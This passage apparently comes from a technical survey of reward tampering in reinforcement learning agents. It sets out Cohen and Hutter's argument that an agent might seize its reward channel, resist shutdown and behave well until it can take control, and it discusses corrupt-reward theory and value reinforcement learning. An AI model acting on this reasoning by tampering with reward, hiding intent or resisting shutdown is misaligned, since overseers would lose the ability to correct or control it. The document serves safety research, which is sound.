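Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" and supported them with "arguments" because they did not have a full proof for each. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard also noted that the arguments are not complete proofs, and objected that the utility function of knowledge-seeking agents is too specialised to be a general solution. It has no term for reward, so designers could not use reward to direct these agents towards useful work. Hibbard proposed computing utility from the agent's learned model of the environment instead of from its observations. He showed in two examples that this can remove the reason to use the delusion box, but designers would have to specify in advance which parts of the model matter. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) later proposed building learning environments in which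 delusion boxes arise naturally, to test whether an agent could learn to pursue an outside objective without being fooled by them.

### From the message hypothesis to control of the channel

An agent that has adopted the message hypothesis may have no reason to tamper. While the channel is intact, the camera's picture matches the box, so the agent can still earn reward by improving the world. Suppose it earns 0.8 a step this way and is certain that controlling the channel would bring 1.0. If a failed attempt would get it switched off, tampering is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 80%. If honest work earned 0.95 a step, the chance would have to be above 95%. The threshold falls if people are likely to switch the agent off anyway. If the agent expected to lose half its remaining steps to a planned replacement, honest work would earn an average of only 0.4 per remaining step.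 Tampering that also prevented the replacement would then be worthwhile with any chance of success above 40%.

Cohen accepts that a weaker agent would hold back. When an interviewer asked whether a moderately advanced agent might do moderate harm, he doubted it, because people would shut off an agent that did anything that looked bad before it had taken over the world. Good behaviour is therefore poor evidence about what the agent believes. An agent convinced of the message hypothesis and an agent convinced of the referent hypothesis would both work hard at improving the world until one of them could take control.

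One of the interviewers questioned whether the difference between message and referent mattered much here, since even an agent with the right goal might want to stop people from getting in its way. Cohen replied with an example in which the reward is a number that a person types in to report how satisfied they are. If the agent believes its reward depends on the person's satisfaction, it has a reason not to take over the world, because the person might not be satisfied with that. It loses that reason if it believes its reward depends on the number typed in and it can supply the number itself. The incentive to gain power exists without the message hypothesis, but believing that hypothesis can remove the main restraint on it.

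Once the agent has control, it still has to maintain it. Cohen and Hutter write in The Conversation that the agent would go on using energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans, because more protection can always reduce the risk a little further. In the interview, Cohen considers an agent that could reduce its chance of losing reward from one in a million to one in ten million. If a million rewards of 1 were at stake, this would be worth only 0.9 of a single reward. The agent would still do it, because nothing in its objective counts against spending the energy.

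The claim that the agent would use all the available energy depends on nothing weighing against that use. In this example, a penalty of one unit of reward for the extra protection would be enough to stop the agent. But the penalty is hard to enforce, because if the designers deduct it from the agent's reward, the deduction has to travel through the channel that the agent now controls.

Ring and Orseau reached a similar result for a simple case in which the environment can overwrite the agent's program. The replacement program always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to give a reward of 0. The original program can set its reward to 1 for as long as it runs, so it loses reward only if it is overwritten. They concluded that the best reward-maximising agent would behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. Unlike a person on drugs, it would keep its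 capacity to reason, and because it needs to fake only the reward, it could still receive accurate information about the world. This result shows why an agent with full control of its reward would not simply become idle, though not that it would succeed in protecting itself.

### Why not alter its own memory?

The interviewers pressed Cohen on why the agent would take over the world when changing a line of its own code seems far easier. An agent able to build a defence against comets should also be able to do that. Cohen first replied that an agent that wants the camera to see a 1 gains nothing by changing its code, because that does not change what the camera sees. But one interviewer pointed out that the reward channel continues past the camera. If reward depends on a memory cell in the computer, the agent could set the cell to its maximum and ignore the camera.

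Cohen granted that this would produce the maximum reward, but only while the computer was safe. People who noticed that the agent had stopped doing its job would shut it down, perhaps the next day, and it would lose all its later rewards. To make the change worthwhile, the agent would also have to prevent anyone from resetting the cell or switching off the machine. It would therefore have the same reason to take power, except that it would be protecting a computer instead of a camera.

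The interviewer was not fully persuaded and suggested that the agent might at least alter its memory first, since that was easier. Cohen answered that if the change had visible effects, people would shut the agent down, and if it had none, it would not matter much strategically. His answer is convincing for an agent that foresees the shutdown and cares about it. It does not rule out an agent that secretly alters its memory and keeps working to avoid suspicion, though that agent would still have a reason to secure the computer if it ever could.

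Controlling the camera also has an advantage that Cohen does not mention. If the rest of the channel works, showing the camera a 1 also puts a 1 in the wire and the memory, so it produces the maximum reward under every message hypothesis. Overwriting the memory does so only if the hypothesis about memory is right. An agent that had not yet settled which link counts could avoid a risky experiment on its own computer by controlling the camera and leaving the later links alone. Cohen makes the related point that an agent already almost certain of maximum reward would have little reason to try something as new as taking its computer apart.

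The interviewers also suggested that the agent might become harmless by editing itself to believe that only the box counts, or by erasing its memory of the times it received less than 1. Cohen replied that an agent has no reason to discard a hypothesis that its observations support, because it could miss a great deal of reward if the hypothesis were true. He also could not think of any model of the world, consistent with the agent's past data, in which forgetting low rewards would bring higher ones. Hibbard proved that, under some usual assumptions, agents will not choose to modify their utility functions. These answers apply to agents that judge a change by its predicted effect on the reward they already pursue. An agent that learned by blind trial and error might find the memory cell first, set it to the maximum and be switched off, without predicting that this would happen.

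## How prior assumptions decide what observation cannot

An undisturbed history is equally likely under the referent and message hypotheses, so the agent keeps the odds it started with. Those starting odds cannot have come from the rewards. In *Subjectivity in Induction*, Gilboa and Samuelson call a preference among theories subjective if it is independent of the data. By this definition, a preference for simple theories and a Bayesian prior are both subjective. Some priors are still more sensible than others. The best-known general proposal is to favour simple hypotheses, but how much this helps depends on which of the two is simpler for a given agent.

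### The simplicity prior

A simplicity prior turns Occam's razor into a formula. Each hypothesis becomes a computer program that predicts observations and rewards, and its length ℓ is the number of bits in the shortest program that does the job. (Mathematicians call this length the Kolmogorov complexity.) The prior weight of a hypothesis H is then

P(H) ∝ 2^(−ℓ(H))

The powers of 2 make sense if one imagines writing programs by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular 10-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of turning up, and each further bit halves that chance.

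For the referent hypothesis R and the message hypothesis M, this gives prior odds of

P(R) / P(M) = 2^(ℓ(M) − ℓ(R))

Only the difference in length between the two hypotheses matters. If the referent hypothesis is 20 bits shorter, it starts out 2²⁰ (about a million) times as probable as the message hypothesis, and this ratio stays the same through any undisturbed history. Twenty bits is less than a computer normally uses to store three letters of text. The odds of 9 to 1 in the earlier examples correspond to a difference of just over 3 bits.

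Evidence can be measured on the same scale. In the test with the sheet of paper, the result multiplied the odds by 1/99, or about 6.6 bits. Three such results would bring a 20-bit lead, odds of about a million to one, down to about even, and a fourth would make the message hypothesis about 92 times as probable as its rival. A 20-bit lead therefore offers little protection against an agent that keeps testing. Its more important effect is that it can discourage the agent from starting. With the stakes used earlier, where a test means giving up one unit of reward and control of the channel would bring an extra 0.2 a step, a test would be worthwhile only if the agent had more than five million steps left. With a 100-bit lead, it would need more steps than any realistic future could provide.

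These numbers depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that a language could use a single 0 to stand for any chosen hypothesis. Changing the language changes every length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translation program, but there is no limit on how large that amount can be. What makes a language "reasonable" is an open problem. The strength of a claim that one hypothesis is 20 bits shorter than another therefore depends on how well the choice of language can be justified.

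### Chess programs and agents that know about cameras

Cohen's third assumption is that the agent has no overwhelming initial bias towards the referent hypothesis. In the Hear This Idea interview, he says he would expect this assumption to fail for a chess program. Its referent hypothesis is "I get reward when I win at chess", which adds very little to the rules of the game. Its message hypothesis is that it is on Earth, where a computer is simulating a chess game, and that it gets reward when this computer scores the game as a win. To make predictions from the message hypothesis, the program would need some account of the computer and its surroundings. If that account took 10,000 bits, a made-up but modest figure, the odds against the message hypothesis would be a number with more than 3,000 digits. Cohen concludes that a rational planner would spend no time on the question and would assume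 that reward comes from winning.

But an agent whose work requires it to understand computers and cameras already has the box, the camera and the wire in its world model, whichever hypothesis is right. Each hypothesis then consists of this shared model plus a short rule that picks out one quantity in it as the reward. The shared model cancels when we subtract one hypothesis's length from the other's, even if it runs to billions of bits. If the model keeps track of a million quantities and numbers them, it takes about 20 bits to pick out either the number on the display or the number in the picture, so neither hypothesis has an advantage. Even if the picture took 3 bits more, the odds would favor the display by only 8 to 1.

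Cohen's magic box makes the referent unusually easy to describe, because it displays how good the world is. Without the box, the agent might have to choose between "reward is how satisfied the operator is" and "reward is the number the operator types". The second is probably much easier to write as a program. Armstrong and Mindermann cite writers in computer science, philosophy, neuroscience and economics who have argued that human values are very complex. If those writers are right, a simplicity prior could favour the message hypothesis from the start.

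In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter discuss a program that learns to imitate people, and a possible subagent inside it that decides where to direct the program's attention. They ask whether this subagent would come to think of its choices as affecting the outside world or only the calculation in progress. They argue that the first idea takes extra bits to specify, even though the program must know a lot about Earth to imitate people, and Earth contains the computer. An agent uses its world model to compare actions, including many that it will never take, so the model must accept any possible action as an input. Even a complete description of Earth does not specify where those inputs go in, so specifying this always takes more bits.

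This strengthens the case that a chess program would ignore the message hypothesis. It gives little support to the same claim about the agent in the box and camera example, because an agent that improves the world, or picks up a sheet of paper, must already connect its actions to the world under both hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter's argument also relies on the subagent's choices never having had a visible effect outside the calculation. So the strength of the bias depends on the agent's task, and Cohen says his assumption could hold for an agent in one setting but not in another.

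Some people would object that a chess program has no beliefs about reward and just wants to win. Cohen thinks this is the same claim in different words. He prefers to say that the program believes reward comes from winning, because this makes it clear that the outcome depends on "an enormous inductive bias", meaning a strong lean towards one hypothesis before any data arrive. Designers can then ask whether a particular system has that bias. (A neural network has no explicit prior, and its biases need not follow program length.)

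A strong bias also has to favour the right thing. Cohen imagines a chatbot that is certain from the beginning that reward means hearing its user say something like "perfect, that's great", and not the state of a wire or memory cell. But it still has to learn what makes it hear those words, and one possibility is interfering with what the microphone picks up.

### Blocking the camera and pressing a button

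If the agent's bias is too weak, designers might try to strengthen it by lengthening the message hypothesis. This is one way to understand the suggestion that they deliberately cover the camera and press a button that means "this reward does not count".

Covering the camera without the button would remove most of the support for the referent hypothesis, so the button at least lets designers disturb the channel without leading the agent to the wrong conclusion.

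Whether the button also counts against the message hypothesis depends on what the agent's program does when someone presses it. If the computer just withholds the reward, the hypothesis needs no amendment and the odds don't change. If the program takes a press to mean that the true reward was something other than the number in the picture, the hypothesis needs an amendment, such as that reward is zero while somebody is pressing the button. The amendment makes the message hypothesis longer, while the referent hypothesis stays the same.

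If the amendment takes 10 bits, it makes the message hypothesis 1,024 times less probable. Odds of 9 to 1 for the referent become about 9,200 to 1. With the same stakes as before, the agent would need about 46,000 steps ahead of it to make a test worthwhile, up from 50. This could be enough to deter an agent from testing if it cares only about the next few thousand rewards.

Pressing the button another thousand times would not make the message hypothesis any longer, because the amendment already covers every press. To lengthen it further, the designers would need new kinds of exceptions. Ten unrelated ones at 10 bits each would, on paper, produce a lead of 100 bits. Cohen suggests that approaches like this might increase the difference in complexity until the agent no longer considers the message hypothesis, and says he would like people to work out whether they are reasonable.

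The exceptions would be hard to keep unrelated. An agent that works with people probably understands what a correction is, so it could replace ten separate amendments with the single amendment "unless the operators have marked the reward as void". Further exceptions of this kind would then require no new amendments.

The lead also lasts only until something else disturbs the channel. If a stray sheet of paper covers the camera when nobody is pressing the button, that one reward (a factor of 9,900 in the earlier calculation) cancels the 9,200-to-1 advantage, as would two deliberate tests. An agent that then adopted the amended hypothesis would want to keep people away from the button as well as the camera, because it expects a reward of zero whenever someone presses the button.

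Designers who can write the prior themselves can more directly favour one explanation of the rewards over another. For example, the 2019 agent of Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter has a prior that penalises memory use for this kind of purpose.

### Simplicity and the preferences behind behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result concerns a related problem, inverse reinforcement learning, where a simplicity prior helps surprisingly little. In this problem, a program observes a person's behavior and tries to infer the reward function behind it, so that the program can pursue the same reward function. Because people make mistakes, the program also has to infer how the person's goals lead to their actions.

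They call this second part the planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. All of a person's rationality and biases are in p. To make things as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy. What remains is to find a pair (p, R) such that

p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

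One would expect Occam's razor to get rid of such odd planners, but several odd pairs are very short.

| Pair | What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| (p, R), the sensible pair | Roughly what other people would suppose | Fairly well, with human biases |
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | Follows π regardless of any reward |
| (p_g, R_π) | To do whatever π prescribes | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
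| (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid doing what π prescribes | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| (−p, −R) | The exact opposite of R | Treats every reward function as if it were its opposite |

The three middle pairs are short because each can be built from the shortest pair that fits the person's behaviour. Applying that pair's planner to its reward function gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the three. For (p_g, R_π), for example, they are "the reward is 1 for the action that π would choose and 0 for any other" and "take the action with the highest reward". So each of these pairs is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair, where c is small in any language that can express such instructions briefly. The last pair differs from the sensible one only by two changes of sign, so their lengths are also within c bits of each other.

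A simplicity prior can favour the sensible pair over any other pair by at most about 1,000 to 1 if c is 10, and by at most 8 to 1 if c is 3. Observing more behaviour will not change those odds, because every pair in the table predicts the same behaviour.

The prior would favour a wrong pair only if the sensible pair were considerably longer than the others, which the theorem doesn't establish and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. They argue that a sensible pair contains a lot of detail about biases, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person, and that centuries of searching have not produced a simple method for inferring preferences from behaviour.

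These are good reasons to think that the sensible pair is long, but it could still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If people act by applying something like a planner to something like a reward function, the shortest program for their behaviour may contain both, and the odd pairs would be slightly longer because they have to compute π first. But a brain might not divide up so neatly, and then there would be no reason to expect the shortest program to contain a sensible pair. Even if it does contain one, the pair with the opposite preferences is only a few bits longer.

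A follow-up post on the Alignment Forum, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, distinguishes interpreting people to predict them from interpreting them to satisfy their preferences. An observer can predict people equally well with any pair in the table, but the choice of pair matters a great deal once the observer acts on the reward function it has inferred.

Armstrong and Mindermann also checked some obvious fixes. Counting running time as well as length does not exclude the odd pairs, at least if planners can read a reward function's source code. Limiting only the planner's length or only the reward function's length does not exclude them either, because in each of the three middle pairs one of the two is trivial. Requiring both to have similar lengths would exclude those three but allow mixtures of them. They conclude that people who agree about what others want must share "normative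 assumptions", which are beliefs about likely preferences and approximate rationality that they did not learn from observation.

Examining how a person makes decisions might provide some of the information that their behaviour cannot. In one example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. She takes the same action in both cases, though her goals are opposite. Her decision algorithm would show which goal she had, but only to someone who already knew that the variable labelled as an estimate from the cards really was one.

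### How far the parallel holds

The planner links a person's preferences to their behaviour much as the reward channel links the referent to the observed reward. The pair (p_g, R_π) closely resembles the message hypothesis, since it treats a person's behaviour, which is evidence of what they want, as the thing they want. In both problems the rival hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior.

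Armstrong and Mindermann's competing hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, so no experiment could distinguish them. An experiment with a sheet of paper can distinguish the message hypothesis from the referent hypothesis, unless the two are claims about the agent's goal, in which case the parallel with Armstrong and Mindermann is closer.

Another difference is that the odd pairs are nearly as short as the best pair for every person and every policy, while the message hypothesis is short only for an agent that already has the channel in its world model. For the chess program, a simplicity prior firmly decides in favour of the hypothesis the designers intended. The theorem therefore does not show that such a prior is useless to an agent that learns from reward.

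### What behaviour reveals once the planner is fixed

Most work on inferring rewards avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming a planner. Typically it assumes that people choose better actions more often, with some randomness. Some ambiguity remains even then. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the standard theorem: under this assumption, behaviour cannot distinguish a reward function r from

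r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β · E[Φ(s′)]

however rich the data. Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, β the discount factor and Φ any bounded function of the state. The person gets a bonus Φ(s) for being in a state and loses the discounted bonus of the state that comes next, which the following step then returns. Over a whole lifetime everything cancels except the bonus of the first state, and that is the same whatever the person does.

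*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for more general state spaces and adds that one can also change the reward freely on events that never occur. In the example of the box and the camera, if nobody ever covers the camera, a covered camera is such an event, so the data place no constraint on its reward.

Both results apply to one fixed environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, cites a 2022 proof that behaviour in several sufficiently different environments can guarantee that an inferred reward transfers to new environments, even if the reward isn't fully identified. In the camera example, variety would help only if some of the environments separated the picture from the display.

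A simplicity prior is more useful when the planner is fixed, because complexity can no longer move from the reward function into the planner. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses priors that favour sparse or low-rank rewards to choose among the many that would produce the same policy. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which studies one player's reward in a game with another, accepts any reward that leads to approximately the same best responses, even if it is not the exact reward. It finds that even such a reward can be impossible to find when the learner sees only one fixed pair of policies.

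All of this depends on the assumed planner being right. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that a plausible assumption can be badly wrong. A common method asks people to compare short sequences of events and assumes that they prefer the one with more reward in it. But people also care about where a sequence leaves them. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. The paper proves that if people choose this way, and the comparisons are between single steps from the same state and connect all the states, then with unlimited data the method learns each state's *value*, meaning the future reward expected from it, rather than its reward.

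In one example, an agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. To reach a goal worth M, it must pass through an unpleasant intermediate state with a reward of −1, and after the goal it returns to the ordinary state. The intermediate state has a high value because the goal comes next, so an agent trained on the learned reward moves there and stays forever, earning −1 per step, the worst possible average. This happens whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), where a small ε means a long wait in the ordinary state. With ε = 0.1, any goal worth more than about 1.12 is enough. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the method's assumption about how people choose is wrong.

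## Treating the reward as evidence about a hidden true reward

An agent that wants the world to be good, and uses its reward only as evidence of how good the world is, would seem to have no reason to hold a sheet of paper in front of the camera. Designers could try to build this attitude into the agent from the start, so that it never has to choose between the message and the referent. But the agent still has to learn from its rewards which states of the world are good, and some of those rewards may be false. It may also have a reason to interfere with its evidence, because it can make its goal easier to reach by changing what it will later believe about that goal.

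### Utility agents and value learners

The simplest agent of this kind, a *utility agent*, uses no reward. Its designers write a utility function that gives every state of the world a number, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. A utility agent that plays chess tries to reach a winning position on the board, whatever its sensors report. To compare it with a reward maximiser, Everitt and Hutter use Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people the most pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world. The reward maximiser would enter the machine, but the utility agent would not.

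The difficulty is writing the utility function. A goal such as making people happy is hard to put into code, and the code also has to work on the agent's internal representation of the world, which designers may be unable to read if it is part of a neural network. Reward avoids both problems because a person can give more of it when they are more satisfied.

In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed a compromise called a value learner. It starts with a probability for each of many possible utility functions and updates these probabilities as it acts and observes. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* describes how it chooses. The agent looks through every possible future history and weights it by how likely the action is to bring it about. It then judges that history by the utility functions it would believe in if the history came to pass. In symbols, the value of an action a is

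V(a) = Σ P(h | a) · Σ P(u | h) · u(h)

where the first sum runs over possible histories h and the second over possible utility functions u.

In the post's example, a drone delivers a sandwich to someone at home or at work, but doesn't know which place the person prefers. Dewey's rule gives the drone a good reason to ask, because it expects to do better once it knows. But if home is closer, the rule can also give it a reason to ask in a way that makes the person say "home". The drone would then believe that home was the right place, and the rule evaluates the delivery using that belief. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when value-learning agents have this kind of motive and constructed an "indifferent" agent that lacks it.

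Hibbard kept the goal fixed and left only the world model to be learned. In his example, he cannot see or hear his dogs but believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares about their happiness, which he can judge only from his mental model of the house.

In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, three on-off variables follow a fixed rule, except that one of them takes the wrong value 1% of the time. The agent can see two of the variables and gets a utility of 1 whenever it sets a switch to match the third. It also has a delusion box that can replace what it sees. While the agent sees the real values, it knows the hidden variable exactly, because that variable always equals the previous value of one of the visible ones. If it starts using the box, its guesses are soon only 99% accurate, and their accuracy drifts towards 50% if it keeps using it. The agent therefore avoids the box. Hibbard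 notes that this reason to avoid the box disappears in a fully predictable world, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe.

The designers of such an agent have to describe its goal before it has a world model. In the example, the description is "the variable that the agent cannot observe". A more realistic one would be "John Smith is healthy", and the agent would have to find both John Smith and his health in its learned model. Hibbard accepts that a description might match nothing in the model, or several things. In the magic box case, "the number that shows how good the world is" could match the display or the camera's picture, so the designers would need a description that fits only the display. This could well be possible, but the designers would be choosing between the two themselves, without using the reward as evidence.

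### True rewards, observed rewards and corruption

If an agent is to learn its goal from rewards that may be false, it needs some beliefs about when they are false. In their 2017 paper on corrupted reward channels, Everitt and colleagues set this up as a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, probabilities for the next state. They gave it two reward functions, one true and one observed, and connected them as follows:

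- The true reward function r\* gives each state s a number from 0 to 1.
- The corruption function C turns the true reward into the observed reward r̂, and can do so differently in each state: r̂(s) = C(s, r\*(s)).

Where the channel works, C leaves the true reward unchanged. In the shower that short-circuits the house robot's sensor, C turns every true reward into 1. In a state where a sheet of paper covers the magic box, C turns every true reward into the number on the paper. The agent sees its state and the observed reward, but never r\* or C.

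This setup assumes that the reward is a report about something else. The agent never considers the signal itself as a possible goal, so it only has to find out which reports are right.

Everitt and his co-authors measured success by *regret*, how much less true reward an agent gets than the best policy for its environment would. Because the agent doesn't know which of many environments it is in, they looked at its worst-case regret, the highest regret it would have in any of them.

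### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose the house robot observes a reward of 0.8 when it bakes cakes and 1 when it stands in the shower. Here are two worlds in which this could happen.

| | Baking cakes | Standing in the shower |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward in both worlds | 0.8 | 1 |
| True reward if the shower reading is false | 0.8 | 0 |
| True reward if the cake reading is false | 0.2 | 1 |

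Over 100 steps, a robot that always showers misses 80 units of true reward if the shower reading is false and none if the cake reading is false. The reverse is true for a robot that always bakes. A robot that spends half its time on each misses 40 in both worlds. No strategy can guarantee a smaller loss, because the losses in the two worlds always add up to 80.

The general proof builds such a pair from any environment.

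1. Take an environment with true reward function r\* and corruption function C. Its twin has the same states and actions, but the true reward is 1 − r\*(s), and the corruption function turns x into C(s, 1 − x).
2. The observed reward in the twin is C(s, 1 − (1 − r\*(s))), which equals C(s, r\*(s)), the observed reward in the original. Any policy therefore produces the same histories with the same probabilities in both.
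3. If a policy earns an expected total of G in true reward over t steps in the original, it earns t − G in the twin.
4. Let M be the highest total that any policy could earn in the original, and m the lowest. The highest total in the twin is then t − m.
5. The policy's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the twin. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.
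6. Now choose the original environment to be the one where M − m is largest. That difference is the greatest regret that any policy could have in any of the environments, so every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half of it.

However cleverly an agent learns, then, its worst-case regret is at best half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof requires the set of environments to contain every true reward function and every corruption function, since otherwise the twin might be missing. Everitt and colleagues say the result is not surprising, because if any corruption is possible, observed rewards have no connection with true ones. They take the theorem as a reason to spell out how the two are connected.

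Worst-case regret also does not depend on how plausible each environment is. The twin of a world with a perfect channel is a world where every report is inverted. Most people would dismiss the twin, but they would have to rely on their prior to do so, because the two worlds produce the same rewards. A simplicity prior would give the perfect channel only a limited advantage, because the twin adds just two subtractions from 1, much as the pair with opposite preferences in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem adds two changes of sign.

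### When only a few states are corrupt

Everitt and his co-authors next tried assumptions that should make the agent's task much easier. They supposed that the designers have made some states safe from corruption, such as those in the lab where they built the agent. At most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. (They considered assuming instead that observed rewards are never far from true ones, but the boat race and the shower both violate this.) They also made the environment easy to work in:

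- The agent can get from any state to any other, so it can never fall into a trap.
- It can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- Good states are common. For example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

They compared an agent that maximises expected observed reward with one that maximises expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. Their Theorem 16 gives environments that satisfy all these assumptions but in which both agents have an average regret per step of

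1 − 1/n

where n is the number of risky states. With ten risky states that is 0.9, and with a hundred it is 0.99.

In the case of ten, suppose there are ten rooms where the agent observes rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two of these are false. After visiting every room, an agent that cares about true reward has to settle on the room it believes has the highest expected true reward. Suppose it chooses the room showing 1.0. The observed rewards would be the same if this room were worth 0.1 and the room showing 0.1 were worth 1.0, while the other eight observed rewards were correct. The agent would then earn 0.1 a step from then on when it could have earned 1.0.

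If the agent's prior made it prefer some other room, there would be another world in which that room was worth only 0.1. The proof fails only for priors that never pick out a single best room. The construction also needs two false readings. If only the 1.0 reading were false, two rooms would really be worth 0.1, which is more bad rooms than the assumption about good states allows.

Caring about true reward does not protect the agent if it cannot tell which reports are false. It can check a room's reward only from inside that room, so it never gets evidence against a false report. Feedback about that room from another room could provide such evidence. Picking at random among several promising rooms, the idea behind quantilisation, would reduce the worst loss, but the agent still would not learn which report was false.

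Theorem 16 is also about the worst case. If two of the ten rooms, chosen at random, had swapped readings, the room showing 1.0 would be the wrong choice a fifth of the time. Its true reward would average 0.9, so the agent's average regret would be 0.1. This is somewhat reassuring when corruption is accidental. But an agent that seeks high readings is especially likely to end up where something has pushed the reading up, as the robot does in the shower, and even more likely if it can push the reading up itself.

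### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter's 2016 proposal, *value reinforcement learning*, deals with the incentive to tamper. The agent learns the true utility function from its rewards and chooses actions by a rule like Dewey's. Without a further restriction, the agent treats every observed reward as accurate, which makes it equivalent to an ordinary reward maximiser.

In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, such an agent tries to lose. It is considering two utility functions:

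| | Neutral position | Lost position | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (the true one) | 0 | −1 | 2/3 |
| u₂ | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

Suppose the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1. It will then observe a reward of 1 in a lost position, which is impossible under u₁, so it will become certain of u₂. Under u₂ the lost position is worth 1, while a neutral position is worth 0 under either function. The agent can foresee that it will become convinced that losing was the aim, so it prefers to lose.

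To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter compare the probability the agent assigns to observing reward r in state s, B(r | s), with the probability it assigns to r being the state's true value, C(r | s). They allow an action only if the two are equal for every reward r in every state s that the action might lead to, and they call such actions *consistency preserving*.

Losing with an intact sensor passes this test, because both sets of beliefs assign probability 2/3 to −1 and 1/3 to 1. Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 fails, because the agent is certain it will observe a 1 but assigns only a 1/3 probability to the position being worth 1.

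The restriction works because it stops the agent from expecting its own action to shift its beliefs. Averaged over the rewards it might observe, its later belief in a utility function u is

Σ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σ C(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = C(u)

The first step replaces B with C, as the restriction permits, and applies Bayes' theorem. C(r | s) then cancels, and the probabilities C(r | s, u) add up to 1. The agent still learns when the reward arrives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to opening a fridge, where deciding to look should not count as evidence that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. They took the principle from Armstrong.

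The value of a permitted action is now

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

in which the observed reward no longer appears. A lost position is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the 0 of a neutral position, so the agent tries not to lose. Nobody had to give it a list of actions that count as tampering.

They also tested this in a small simulation with five situations and four sensor conditions (working, inverted, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3). The ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with a working sensor.

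### What the restriction takes for granted

The agent's two sets of beliefs must agree wherever the sensor works. To ensure this, Everitt and Hutter suggest picking a few states where the designers are sure the sensor works and calculating C from the agent's predictions there. In the simulation, two well-chosen states were enough to recover the probabilities of all ten utility functions. This requires little of the designers, but they must know which states are trustworthy, and the agent could not have learned that from its rewards. Everitt and Hutter leave open how well the method would work if the beliefs agreed only approximately.

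They also assume that the agent always has at least one permitted action, and that its sensor stays intact unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. A sheet of paper that blows in front of the camera violates the second assumption. The agent did not foresee the paper, so the restriction did not rule out the action that preceded it, and the agent would treat the false reward as accurate. Their result covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and they list an extension to longer sequences as future work.

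Some tampering remains possible. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in a neutral position, where both utility functions give 0. But the restriction removes the agent's reason to tamper, and Everitt and Hutter expect that to be enough because tampering usually takes effort.

Choosing which utility functions to include among the candidates is harder. One candidate expresses the message hypothesis as a goal by valuing each state at whatever reward the agent receives there. Everitt and Hutter point out that this function always fits the observed reward, whether or not the agent has interfered with its sensor. Rewards observed without interference therefore cannot reduce its probability relative to that of the function the designers meant.

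How much this matters depends on the probabilities the agent assigns. Suppose an unrestricted agent gives 90% probability to the intended function and 10% to the function that values received reward, and it maximises the probability-weighted average of the two. Honest work has a true value of 0.8 and brings a reward of 0.8.

| | Value with 90% on the intended function | Value with 10% on the intended function |
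|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Work, with the sensor fixed at 1 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Stop work, with the sensor fixed at 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If the agent assigns 90% probability to the intended reward function, it has a slight reason to tamper with its sensor and a strong reason to keep working. If it assigns only 10%, it would rather tamper with the sensor and stop working than work without tampering, though its best option, if available, is to tamper and keep working.

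The restriction would forbid the fixed sensor in both columns, because the agent still thinks the state might not really be worth 1. But if the agent gave the intended function a probability of only one in a thousand, its two sets of beliefs would differ by 0.001. A check that tolerated errors of that size would allow the action.

Everitt and Hutter suggest that functions of this kind may have too little prior probability to matter. Alternatively, designers could admit only utility functions that ignore the state of the sensor, but they would need to know which part of the agent's world model represents the sensor. Everitt and Hutter sketch a way around this using utility functions that add up the same small calculation over every part of the world. The sensor is a tiny part of the world, so changing it could make only a tiny difference to the total. This works for goals that apply everywhere,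 such as having as many happy people as possible, but not for a goal that concerns one chessboard.

### Tampering with what the reward function sees

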